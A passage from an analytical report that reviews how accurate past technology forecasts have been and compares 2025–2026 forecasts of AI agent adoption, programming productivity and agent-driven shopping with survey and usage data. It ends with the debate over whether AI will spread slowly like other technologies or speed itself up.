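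Agarwal and Bayus (2002), in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, doubt that falling prices are the main cause of a sales takeoff. The first versions of a new product are usually primitive, and they argue that sales take off when new companies enter the market and improve the product. They support this with American consumer and industrial products from the past 150 years. Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007) object that both explanations treat price and the arrival of new companies as independent causes, although cheaper parts can attract competitors and competitors can push prices down. Someone forecasting sales of AI pins could reasonably watch both prices and new entrants, and neither looked promising by the end of 2025, after the buyouts and closures among the startups.

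### What happened to old technology forecasts

The largest studies of technology forecasts began as work for the US Department of Defense, which wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, checked about 300 old forecasts against what happened. They recorded nine attributes of each, including its method, technology and time horizon. Only method and time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones.

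Experts were better than numerical methods at predicting whether something would happen, and worse at predicting when. This agrees with the record of Weiser, Kurzweil and the European experts on ambient intelligence.

Researchers later extended the study to a much larger sample, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). They extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and were able to check 1,055 of them. Forecasts that extended numerical trends again did best, and six of the eight methods did significantly better than a random guess. The researchers tried but failed to predict from a forecast's attributes whether it would be accurate. A good method and a short horizon make a forecast more likely to be right, but they don't make any single forecast trustworthy.

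Carie Mullins, who worked on both studies, then looked only at forecasts made at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) collected 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects from population to space travel, of which 435 could be checked. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast for 2000 was right if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that displays in glasses and contact lenses would be the main interface in 2019. By this rule the prediction would have been right if that had happened by 2025, but it did not.

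| Method | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a numerical trend | 80 | 48% |
| Extending a trend described in words | 37 | 41% |
| Models that link several variables | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

The ranking is less reliable than it looks, because the forecasts for most methods came from only a few documents. All but one of the expert forecasts came from a single report published in 1964, so expert opinion may have done badly because of that report rather than the method. The report's wording also caused problems. For example, one forecast was that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. Among forecasts that extended numerical trends, the success rate ranged from 20 percent for a United Nations report on agriculture to 68 percent for a NASA report on space,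 so the subject may have mattered as much as the method.

Mullins concluded that every method beat a random guess, which would have been right 21 percent of the time. The data do not support this for expert opinion. Mullins tested only whether each method did significantly worse than guessing, and a method can pass that test without being better than guessing. Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, was not convinced by its comparison with random guesses or by the one Fye and colleagues made. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, he explains that forecasters can look accurate by sticking to easy questions, such as whether the world's population will grow. It would be better to compare forecasts with a simple alternative, such as extending a straight line, on the same questions.

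Mullins found that forecasts looking ten years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years ahead all succeeded about a third of the time. This is consistent with the earlier finding that short-range forecasts do better, since all of these were long-range. The scoring rule may also hide some decline in accuracy at longer ranges, because it allows a 30-year forecast to miss by nine years and a ten-year forecast by only three.

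### The forecasts that never came true

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too early as too late, and Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts. This seems to clash with IDC's headset forecasts, which were almost always too high.

The difference comes mainly from what the researchers could measure. A forecast can be early or late only if the event eventually happens. Of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's statistical analysis, only the 236 that predicted something that had happened could be counted as early or late. If AR headsets never sell 20 million a year, IDC's forecast that they would do so by 2021 will count as a failure in a study of this kind, but never as too early.

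The expert forecasts in Mullins's sample show this effect. The predicted events that did happen came, on average, about six years sooner than predicted, which on its own would make the experts look pessimistic. But more than two-thirds of their forecasts did not come true, a sign that they were too optimistic about what was possible.

### Which results apply to consumer devices

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in the last third of the 20th century. A panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts both good and timely, but Albright reported that about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate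 than others, though they could not say why.

That result is not a reason to expect 80 percent accuracy from forecasts of smart glasses, because Kahn and Wiener predicted innovations and Albright's panel judged whether they had occurred. Mullins uses flying cars to illustrate the difference between a product existing and becoming commonplace. A forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true because someone had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not. Nearly all forecasts of device sales are of the second kind.

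Numerical trends are also harder to use for forecasting devices, because they work best when there is a long, steady series to extend, such as a region's population. In 2017 IDC had only a few years of headset figures, and its forecast of 57 percent annual growth did not continue any trend in them. The simplest trend method, repeating the latest figure, would have come close to the actual result.

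Older research on market forecasts is more relevant to device sales. Armstrong and Grohman, in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Long-Range Market Forecasting*, found evidence that objective methods are more accurate than subjective ones and that their advantage grows when conditions change quickly. Armstrong, Brodie and McIntyre (1987) reviewed many such comparisons in *Forecasting Methods for Marketing*. In long-range forecasting, econometric models, which estimate demand from causes such as price and income, were more accurate than extending past trends in all seven comparisons in one set. In a second set of 20 studies, they were more accurate than the alternatives in 15, equally accurate in three and less accurate in two.

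Armstrong and colleagues add that such a model needs the right causes and the direction of each one's effect, but not precise estimates. Even these are hard to establish for a new device, because nobody has yet seen how demand responds to its price or battery life. Green and Armstrong recommend a simpler tool, the index model, when many causes matter and a good deal is known about them. The forecaster lists everything known to help or hurt a product and adds up the points on each side. For Humane's pin, the points against would have included a separate subscription, another device to charge and a phone that already did most of the same things.

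Another common recommendation is to combine several forecasts, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Armstrong and colleagues suggest using the median of between five and 20 people's judgments. They also found that deep expertise in a subject helps people estimate current sales but hardly helps them predict how sales will change. Combining forecasts would have done little for AR headsets, since IDC, ABI Research and Juniper Research were all far too high. The forecasters need different information or different sources of error, which analysts who talk to the same manufacturers may not have.

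Tetlock's studies of political experts are slowly providing better evidence on long-range judgment. The experts answered precise questions about periods of one to 25 years, and Tetlock and colleagues published further long-range results in 2023. In the earlier results, accuracy fell toward chance over about five years, although Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate how far it fell. Because the questions were political, guessing that little will change tends to work well on them too. The same guess would have worked well for headset shipments and badly for display-less glasses.

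Gentry (2003), in *Forecasting Consumer Adoption of Technological Innovation*, reports a consensus that no single diffusion model is best for every situation. The Bass model can still be useful for a young device if the forecaster runs it with several ceilings. For the speakers in the table, the forecaster would publish both 34 and 65 percent for year seven, with a probability for each. The forecaster could also say in advance that a fall in the number of new owners in year four would point to the lower figure.

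## Forecasts about AI agents compared with their use so far

AI agents are too new to fit a reliable Bass curve to their adoption. OpenAI released Codex, its agent for programming and office work, in April 2025, and Perplexity, a search company, released Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, that July. But companies and analysts were already forecasting what percentage of people or businesses would use agents and by when, and some of those dates have passed.

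### What counts as an agent

An AI agent works through several steps with little supervision, so it can find a flight, fill in the form and book it, rather than suggest a flight as a chatbot can. People who count agents differ on what separates them from chatbots.

In its late-2024 forecast about AI agents, Deloitte left out chatbots and the "co-pilots" that suggest code or text, though it acknowledged that people often call them agents. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, examined the records of Comet users and counted a request as agent use only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as email. They did not count web searches, because these change nothing outside the conversation.

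*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's records and treated Codex as the agent and ChatGPT as the chatbot. This division is convenient but rough, because in one week of June 2026, 22 percent of ChatGPT exchanges used an external tool and 40 percent of Codex exchanges used none.

Companies have a reason to call their products agents even when they aren't. In June 2025 Gartner (2025) described "agent washing", in which companies rename existing chatbots and automation software as agents. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents had real ones. If "thousands" meant 2,000, counting every company that made the claim would have given a total about 15 times Gartner's estimate.

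### Deloitte's forecast for 2025

Deloitte predicted that 25 percent of companies using generative AI would launch agent "pilots or proofs of concept" in 2025, rising to 50 percent in 2027. A pilot can involve one team for a few weeks, so this forecast was easy to meet. Deloitte reported that only 30 percent of generative AI pilots reached full production. Its press release used the same 25 percent figure for companies that would "deploy" agents, which is harder than piloting them.

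In a survey of about 2,000 people that McKinsey (2025) published in November, 39 percent said their organizations had begun experimenting with agents. Based on McKinsey's separate figures for large and smaller organizations, roughly another 24 percent were already "scaling" agents, meaning that they were expanding their use in at least one part of the business.

| Deloitte's 25 percent, read as | Compared with | Outcome | Error ratio |
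|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that launch a pilot | McKinsey: experimenting or scaling | about 63% | 0.4 |
| Companies that launch a pilot | A later Deloitte survey: tested or deployed agents | 42% | 0.6 |
| Companies that deploy agents | McKinsey: scaling | about 24% | 1.0 |

Deloitte's forecast of pilots was probably too low. On the loosest count, companies passed its figure for 2027 two years early. The comparison is inexact because McKinsey included organizations that did not use generative AI, which lowers its percentages. Its respondents had also probably not read Deloitte's definition of an agent, and some may have counted chatbots, which would raise the percentages.

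### Gartner's forecasts for 2026 and beyond

In June 2025, Gartner forecast that 33 percent of enterprise applications, the programs companies use for jobs such as accounting and sales, would contain agents by 2028, up from less than 1 percent in 2024. In August, Gartner (2025) forecast that 40 percent would have "task-specific" agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5 percent.

Both press releases quote the same analyst, Anushree Verma, but their forecasts are hard to reconcile. Growth at a constant yearly rate from 1 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2028 would reach about 6 percent at the end of 2026, a seventh of the August forecast. Both forecasts can be right only if "task-specific agents" is a much broader category than "agentic AI", or if software companies remove agents after 2026.

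The August release is also inconsistent. The forecast in its headline is 40 percent, but the one in its text is "up to 40%", which would still be correct if the outcome were 10 percent.

The forecast's deadline is 31 December 2026. Scoring the forecast would take a list of applications and a rule for deciding which ones contain an agent, and Gartner's release has neither. An application would count even if no customer ever used its agent, just as every phone with Siri counts as having a voice assistant. Software companies can therefore make the forecast come true on their own by adding agents, and Gartner told their executives that they had three to six months to settle on a strategy or risk falling behind.

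Gartner also forecast that companies would cancel more than 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or weak control of risks. That is less gloomy than it sounds, given that 70 percent of generative AI pilots were not reaching full production. The number of projects could also still grow rapidly. If companies had 1,000 projects under way in 2025, started 3,000 more by the end of 2027 and cancelled 1,800 of the total, the cancellation rate would be 45 percent, but the number of live projects would have more than doubled.

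Gartner didn't specify whether its cancellation forecast covers only projects already running in June 2025 or every project started before the deadline. If 300 of the 1,800 cancellations in the example came from the original 1,000 projects, the forecast would be wrong for those projects, at 30 percent, but right for all projects started before the deadline.

| Gartner's forecast | Deadline | Obstacle to scoring it |
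|---|---|---|
| 40% of enterprise applications have task-specific agents | End of 2026 | No list of applications; "up to" in the text |
| More than 40% of agent projects cancelled | End of 2027 | No count of projects; unclear starting group |
| A third of agent installations combine agents with different skills | 2027 | No count of installations |
| 33% of enterprise applications include agentic AI | 2028 | Conflicts with the forecast for 2026 |
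| Agents make 15% of day-to-day work decisions | 2028 | Nobody counts work decisions |

Revenue forecasts differ as much as forecasts of use. In Gartner's best case, agents would account for more than $450 billion of enterprise application revenue in 2035. Precedence Research, which Yang and colleagues cite, expects the entire agent market to grow from $8 billion in 2025 to $199 billion in 2034. At the 43 percent annual growth this implies, the market would reach about $285 billion in 2035, well short of Gartner's figure for enterprise applications alone.

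### What companies report

McKinsey repeated its survey in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40 percent of respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share among smaller organizations stayed at 22 percent, despite heavy publicity during the year.

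In any single part of a business, the shares are much lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives the same survey's figures by department:

| Department | Organizations scaling agents there, mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| IT | 12% |
| Knowledge management | 11% |
| Software engineering | 10% |
| Manufacturing | 3% |

The 10 percent figure for software engineering is oddly low, because about 20 percent of the same respondents, and 31 percent of those at large companies, said their organizations were scaling coding agents. Some may have been thinking of programmers in the IT department, or of coding agents that other staff use. Since one survey produced figures of 10 and 20 percent for nearly the same activity, small differences between surveys mean little.

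Other surveys vary more widely. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* reported that 79 percent of respondents to a survey by Genpact, a business services company, had agents in production, but only 20 percent used them broadly and consistently across departments. A 2024 forecast that half of companies would be using agents by now would have been too low compared with the first figure, but 2.5 times the second.

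Companies also disagree about how much freedom agents should have. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, describes two VentureBeat surveys of organizations that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75 percent let agents change live systems after automated checks alone or were preparing to allow it within a year. In August, the figure was 56 percent. A 19-point fall in one month is more likely to reflect different respondents than a widespread change in policy. Because the question combines current practice with plans, the share already allowing such changes may not have fallen at all.

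Companies' plans and expectations for AI have been only partly reliable so far. According to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the share of respondents who had expected AI to shrink their workforce over the past year was about double the share who reported that it had. Deloitte's 2026 survey found that 74 percent of companies planned to deploy agents within two years, a forecast that can be checked in 2028.

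Official statistics are less useful for measuring the use of agents, because the US Census Bureau asks firms about AI of every kind. The closest substitute is a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, whose organizers included staff of three central banks. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 percent of firms used AI and that executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The survey also asked about AI in general, so 69 percent is an upper limit on the share of those firms using agents, unless some executives did not know what their staff were using.

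### Records of use at OpenAI and Perplexity

Usage records don't depend on what survey respondents think an agent is, though each set covers only one company's customers. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenAI, counted the people who used Codex in the 28 days to 11 June 2026. They also measured Codex's share of the tokens (small pieces of text and code) that users generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined.

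| Users | Used Codex | Codex's share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| People with personal accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| People with company accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | almost all | 99.8% |

The two columns differ because a few people use agents very heavily. If 1 percent of people with personal accounts use Codex to generate 16.5 percent of all tokens, each of them generates about 20 times as many tokens there as the average person generates in ChatGPT. An agent also writes commands and code for its own use, so token counts overstate how much more its user gets done.

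The average engineer with a company account produced 27 percent of their tokens in Codex, yet Codex accounted for 88 percent of these engineers' combined tokens. Both can be true because heavy users count for more in the total. If nine engineers each generate 1,000 tokens in ChatGPT and a tenth generates 50,000 in Codex, the average engineer's Codex share is 10 percent, but Codex's share of the total is 85 percent. The average share is the better measure of how far agents have spread, and for legal staff it was only 1.9 percent.

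The number of people using Codex each week rose more than fivefold between January and June 2026, and people also gave it larger jobs. An automated classifier estimated how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of personal users who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1 percent in December 2025 to 25.6 percent in May 2026. The classifier may misjudge individual jobs, and its estimates are based on what people asked for, which Codex did not always deliver.

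The fastest adoption on record was at OpenAI. In January 2026, its legal and recruiting staff barely used Codex. By early April, Codex produced about 20 percent of their tokens, and a month later about 75 percent. OpenAI had run training sessions and put no limit on how much its staff could use. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that the company isn't typical, but they argue that it shows what agent use may look like elsewhere once the obstacles are gone. They note that outside companies' use in mid-2026 resembled OpenAI's in the second half of 2025.

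Using that comparison to forecast that other companies will follow OpenAI's path about eight months later would be risky, because OpenAI's staff know the product unusually well and pay nothing extra to use it. A law firm, for example, has to decide which confidential files an agent may open and who will check its work.

Perplexity's records cover an earlier period, 9 July to 22 October 2025. Yang and colleagues report that the average person in the first group to get access to Comet made nine times as many requests to its agent as the average person in the last group, who got access on 2 October. They see this as the familiar pattern of keen early adopters, but the first group had 15 weeks to make requests and the last had three. Per week of access, the first group made less than twice as many requests.

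People in digital technology made up 28 percent of those who tried Comet's agent. People in manufacturing, agriculture and public safety were among the groups that used it least relative to their numbers. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools that developers have published for agents, also describes agents that take actions as concentrated in computer work.

Programming is the clearest case of rapid adoption. According to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), earlier studies of GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code, found signs of coding agents in close to 30 percent of projects in early 2026 and in 76 percent of new ones. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counted 16.46 million public commits (saved sets of changes to code) that credited an AI tool in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier. Claude Code, Anthropic's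 coding agent, accounted for 87 percent of them. The count includes only commits that name a tool, so it probably misses many AI-assisted commits and overstates the share of any tool that adds its name by default.

Programmers had several advantages in using agents. Their work is already on a computer, they can run tests to see whether an agent's code works, and they can undo a bad change. Someone whose agent sends the wrong email to a client has no similar way to catch the mistake with a test or undo it.

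People new to agents also struggle to give instructions. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) observed 31 people using agents for the first time. Many didn't know what the agents could do, how much detail to give or whether they should step in while the agent worked. Their feedback was still generous, and some praised agents that had failed at the task. Feedback like this might have led a company to forecast strong demand.

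### Altman's forecast and programmers' output

In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI believed the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". The forecast is almost impossible to refute as worded, since even a 10 percent chance would justify "might". But most readers probably took it as a prediction that this would happen, which can be tested.

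Workers began using agents in 2025, mostly to write code. Whether agents changed companies' output is harder to establish, and the best evidence comes from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined public GitHub records for more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on when each began using AI tools. It matched every developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared their later output.

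The study distinguished three generations of coding tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; agents that work alongside the programmer; and agents that work alone and deliver finished code. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140 percent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. The increase was far smaller at the stages closer to a finished product.

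| What developers produced with all three kinds of tool | Multiple of the level without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with human bottlenecks. Someone has to decide what to build, review the code and publish the result. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is about 0.25, which is low. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights for both shows what that means:

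output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

With code and human effort both at 1, output is 1. Raising code to 2.8 with human effort unchanged raises output to 1.24. Raising code without limit takes output only to 1.26, so in this model better coding agents alone would add almost nothing more. Output would rise further only if AI also took over some of the reviewing and releasing, or if people found ways to do them faster.

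*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. The result fits the middle of Demirer and colleagues' table. But developers under such an order can split one change into two, and even a real doubling of pull requests is weak evidence of how many finished products reach customers.

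Customers have not obviously benefited yet. Demirer and colleagues also tracked new applications in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace, and a growing share had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them.

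Their data leave out software that companies build for themselves, which could matter a great deal. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents. Such software would not appear in an app store, and if it replaces a subscription, the seller loses the revenue that the customer saves.

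The matched comparison may also overstate the tools' effect, because people tend to adopt a new tool when they are about to start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by looking at trends before adoption and by repeating the analysis on coding tools without AI. The other research they cite is mixed. A randomized trial from 2025 found that agentic tools made experienced developers 19 percent less productive, while observational studies found gains of 35 to 40 percent.

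Outside software, the evidence for Altman's forecast is weak. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Altman was right that agents would start work in 2025 and that they would change the output of programmers who adopted them, but he was wrong if he meant the output of companies in general. A month after making the forecast, he wrote that people would mostly spend their time in 2025 as they had in 2024, which described the year better.

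The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years. Yang and colleagues cite a much larger forecast from the consultancy PwC, that agents could contribute $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year by 2030, or roughly 2 to 4 percent of the world economy. The executives may be too cautious, as most forecasters of AI progress were in Todd's review. Johnston and colleagues offer a reason to expect larger gains later. When factories first replaced steam engines with electric motors, they kept the old layout and gained little. The big improvements came after they rebuilt the factory floor around many small motors. That took decades, but companies can rearrange software much more cheaply than machinery.

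### Shopping by agents

Some of the largest forecasts for AI agents concern shopping. In October 2025 McKinsey projected that agents could "orchestrate" up to $1 trillion of American retail sales by 2030, and $3 trillion to $5 trillion worldwide. The investment bank Morgan Stanley projected $190 billion to $385 billion for the United States, or 10 to 20 percent of online sales. At those percentages, total online sales would be about $1.9 trillion, and McKinsey's upper figure for the United States would be about half of that.

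The gap probably comes more from how analysts define "orchestrate" than from different views of the future. If someone asks ChatGPT to recommend running shoes, follows a link and pays on the shop's own website, an analyst who counts every sale an assistant influenced would include the shoes, but one who counts only purchases an agent completes would not. Influenced sales will always be the larger number and are much harder to observe.

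The limited evidence on completed purchases weighs against the high forecasts. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy single items from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. By March 2026 OpenAI was retreating from the feature and letting merchants handle payment themselves. Walmart, which had sold through Instant Checkout, reported that people were about a third as likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to its website.

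In Yang and colleagues' records of requests to Comet's agent in 2025, shopping accounted for 10 percent, almost all of it for goods rather than services. Searching for products and filtering the results was among the five most common tasks of any kind, at 6 percent of requests, but making a purchase was not. Over time, requests shifted toward work, study and job hunting. Comet's first users are also a sample that favors forecasts of shopping by agent, since until October most people needed a subscription of $20 to $200 a month to use it.

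A ten percent share of requests does not measure spending, since one request to book a holiday could be worth more than 100 searches for socks. Spending per household better shows what the forecasts require. The United States has about 130 million households, so Morgan Stanley's range works out at roughly $1,500 to $3,000 per household in 2030, including households that never use an agent. OC&C's failed forecast for voice shopping required about $560 from each home with a speaker.

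Unlike smart speakers, shopping agents can show pictures and compare prices on a screen, and ChatGPT already has a huge audience. These advantages help most with choosing a product, which is also what people have mainly used agents for. Shops already store their customers' cards and addresses, so an agent that takes over the payment saves only a few clicks, and the customer has to trust it with money. A forecast of sales that assistants influence could therefore come true by 2030 while a forecast of sales that agents complete turns out badly wrong. Neither McKinsey's forecast nor Morgan Stanley's can be scored until someone decides which of these sales to count.

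## What carries over from consumer devices to AI agents

OC&C's forecast for voice shopping was at least six times too high, and Morgan Stanley's forecast for shopping by agents requires far more spending per household than OC&C's did. The comparison matters only if agents resemble smart speakers in the ways that made voice shopping fail. There is now a little evidence on whether they do, because the 2026 holiday season was the first in which millions of people had a shopping agent on their phones.

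### Reasons to expect the same errors

Having access to an agent is different from using it. In September 2026 Meta released Muse, a free personal agent that can place orders in online shops. *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports that people had downloaded it more than 20 million times by the end of November. Between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million of orders from AI agents, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). *Agentic BFCM* (2026), by the fraud-prevention company Forter, puts the average agent order at $218. At that average, Stripe's total comes to about 92,000 orders, or about one for every 220 downloads of Muse. Stripe handles only some online payments, but even ten times as many orders would mean only about one for every 22 downloads.

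Surveys of AI shopping again give much higher numbers than sales records. In *Here Come the Shopping Bots* (2025), Morgan Stanley estimated from a survey that 23 percent of Americans, or about 60 million adults, had bought something through AI in the past month. If each had placed one order of $98, Forter's average for purchases without an agent, they would have spent about $6 billion that month. A year later, with better agents available, Stripe processed agent orders at a rate of about $150 million a month over the busiest weekend. Many respondents had probably asked a chatbot for advice and then paid in the ordinary way. Some speaker owners who reported shopping by voice had probably done something similar.

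More shoppers also planned to use AI than did. The National Retail Federation found that 59 percent of American shoppers intended to use AI for that weekend's shopping (Bisaha, *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*, 2026). The software company Salesforce later reported that one in five shoppers had begun their Cyber Week shopping with AI (The Agile Brand Guide, *The First Agentic Holiday Season*, 2026). Shoppers can use AI without starting with it, so the true gap is smaller than the difference between these figures.

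It is not known whether people who try an AI agent keep using it. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, said that customers "seem to be coming back" but gave no number. Amazon made similarly vague statements about Alexa while its own records showed that few buyers came back to it.

People are also wary of letting software spend their money. In *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, Wahba (2026) reports that 54 percent of adults have used AI for a shopping task but only 23 percent trust it to handle transactions. Visa had 22 agents each make 15 shopping trips for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57 percent of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. If an agent saves its user ten minutes on each order and a wrong order takes 30 minutes to fix, the agent saves time overall only if it gets fewer than one in three orders wrong.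 The agents in Visa's test failed on 43 percent of trips. Users could also lose money. Landymore cites a report that more banks are telling customers they are on their own if someone hacks their agent.

Many of the forecasts come from companies that sell agents or advice about them. Salesforce, which sells shopping agents to retailers, forecast $75.8 billion of "AI-driven" sales in Cyber Week, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026). That is more than two and a half times what Americans spent online on Black Friday and Cyber Monday combined, so the forecast presumably covers other countries and more days. It must also include many purchases in which AI played a minor part.

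A forecast can be accurate even when the forecaster has something to sell. Adobe, which also sells software for AI agents, predicted in September that Americans would spend $15.1 billion online on Cyber Monday. They spent $15.6 billion, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), an error ratio of 0.97. Adobe was predicting an established quantity two months ahead from its own records of earlier years, but nobody has such records for agents.

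### Reasons to expect a different outcome

AI agents need no new hardware. Meta took about 14 months to sell its first 2 million pairs of glasses, while Muse reached ten times that number of downloads in under three months. More than a billion people already use AI, and a company can add an agent to a chat app they open every day. This easier distribution removes part of what held back headsets and AI pins, but not what held back voice shopping. Siri and Google Assistant were also free and already on people's phones, but few people used them to buy things.

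Agents also improve within months, whereas Humane could not turn its pin into a better device after customers had bought it. OpenAI withdrew from its first attempt at checkout inside ChatGPT in March 2026, and by November it had introduced a wallet that lets agents pay by card within limits the customer sets. Updates reach every user at once, so people who gave up on an agent in the spring may find a much better one in the autumn. That helps if they gave up because the agent made mistakes, but better agents may not change the minds of people who enjoy browsing or would rather choose for themselves.

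Businesses track savings more closely than households do. A company that answers a million customer calls a year knows what each call costs and can see within weeks whether an agent handles calls more cheaply, whereas few people calculate what a smart speaker saves them. This difference is probably the best argument that agents will spread further than consumer devices did, and programmers' rapid adoption of coding agents supports it.

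But many benefits are harder to measure than the cost of a phone call. Amazon had better data on its customers than almost any other company, yet for years it relied on an estimate of how much extra shopping the Echo caused. Merchants now have a similar problem with agents. *The Agent Advantage*, an October 2026 survey by the payments news and research company PYMNTS, found that 90 percent of merchants saw signs of AI shopping, but none of those selling through their own sites or apps could consistently trace an AI-driven visit through to a purchase.

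The forecasting record since early 2025 also suggests that agents may fare differently from consumer devices. Forecasts of AI companies' revenue and their models' test scores have mostly been too low, and agents have more in common with those models than with headsets. But agents that place orders for households also depend on shops, banks and shopping habits, which don't affect test scores.

### The view that people and organizations set the pace

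The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will spread slowly even if it improves fast. They also class electricity and the internet as "normal," so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a technology from the products people build with it, and both from its spread, or diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and convincing law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. In slides for a World Bank talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan further divides diffusion into early adoption, when people try a tool within their existing way of working, and adaptation, when organizations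 and habits change to suit it. Each stage has its own speed, so models can improve every few months without law firms changing their procedures as often. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to lag by decades where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine.

Rapid downloads are consistent with this view. In a later guide to their argument, which daily.dev summarizes, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can now get AI tools instantly but maintain that integrating them into work still takes time. Generative AI use fits that description so far, since most American adults have used it but few rely on it for much of their work.

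Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but predict that "the speed of human and organizational change" will limit its effects more than its abilities will. For example, AI may find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years because of safety risks and regulation. They want researchers to ask how trials could become faster, and they criticize people who treat existing institutions as fixed.

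The record of consumer devices supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view less than it first seems to. They expect useful technology to spread slowly, but people mostly turned down headsets, AI pins and voice shopping. Early figures can look the same whether people are adopting a technology slowly or rejecting it. Factories were slow to adopt electric motors but eventually all did, while voice shopping never became common even after tens of millions of homes had speakers. A low number of agent orders in 2026 could be the start of either pattern.

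### Replies from people who expect AI to speed itself up

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, by the blogger oliviahelens, objects to the comparison with earlier technologies. It argues that AI's first effects may be gradual, but that this doesn't show its later effects will resemble those of electricity. The objection is sound if a radically new technology would also start gradually, because a gradual start then wouldn't distinguish it from a normal one. But the objection gives no reason to expect a sudden change.

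The main reason people give is that AI could take over AI research. Prospect contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the work on the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems that do research will produce better systems, which will do research even faster. These systems could also do much of the work of putting AI to use, such as connecting old software, rewriting procedures and training staff, so adoption would depend less on how quickly people can do that work.

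How much AI could speed up adoption by doing the software work depends on how much of the delay that work causes. Suppose a company needs 24 months to adopt agents, with 18 spent on software work and six on decisions that managers, lawyers and customers have to make. AI that did the software work instantly would cut the total to six months, making adoption four times as fast. If the human decisions took 18 of the 24 months instead, the total would fall only to 18 months, making adoption 1.3 times as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect believe that human decisions cause most of the delay, while Kokotajlo expects AI to be capable enough that people will hand over many of those decisions too.

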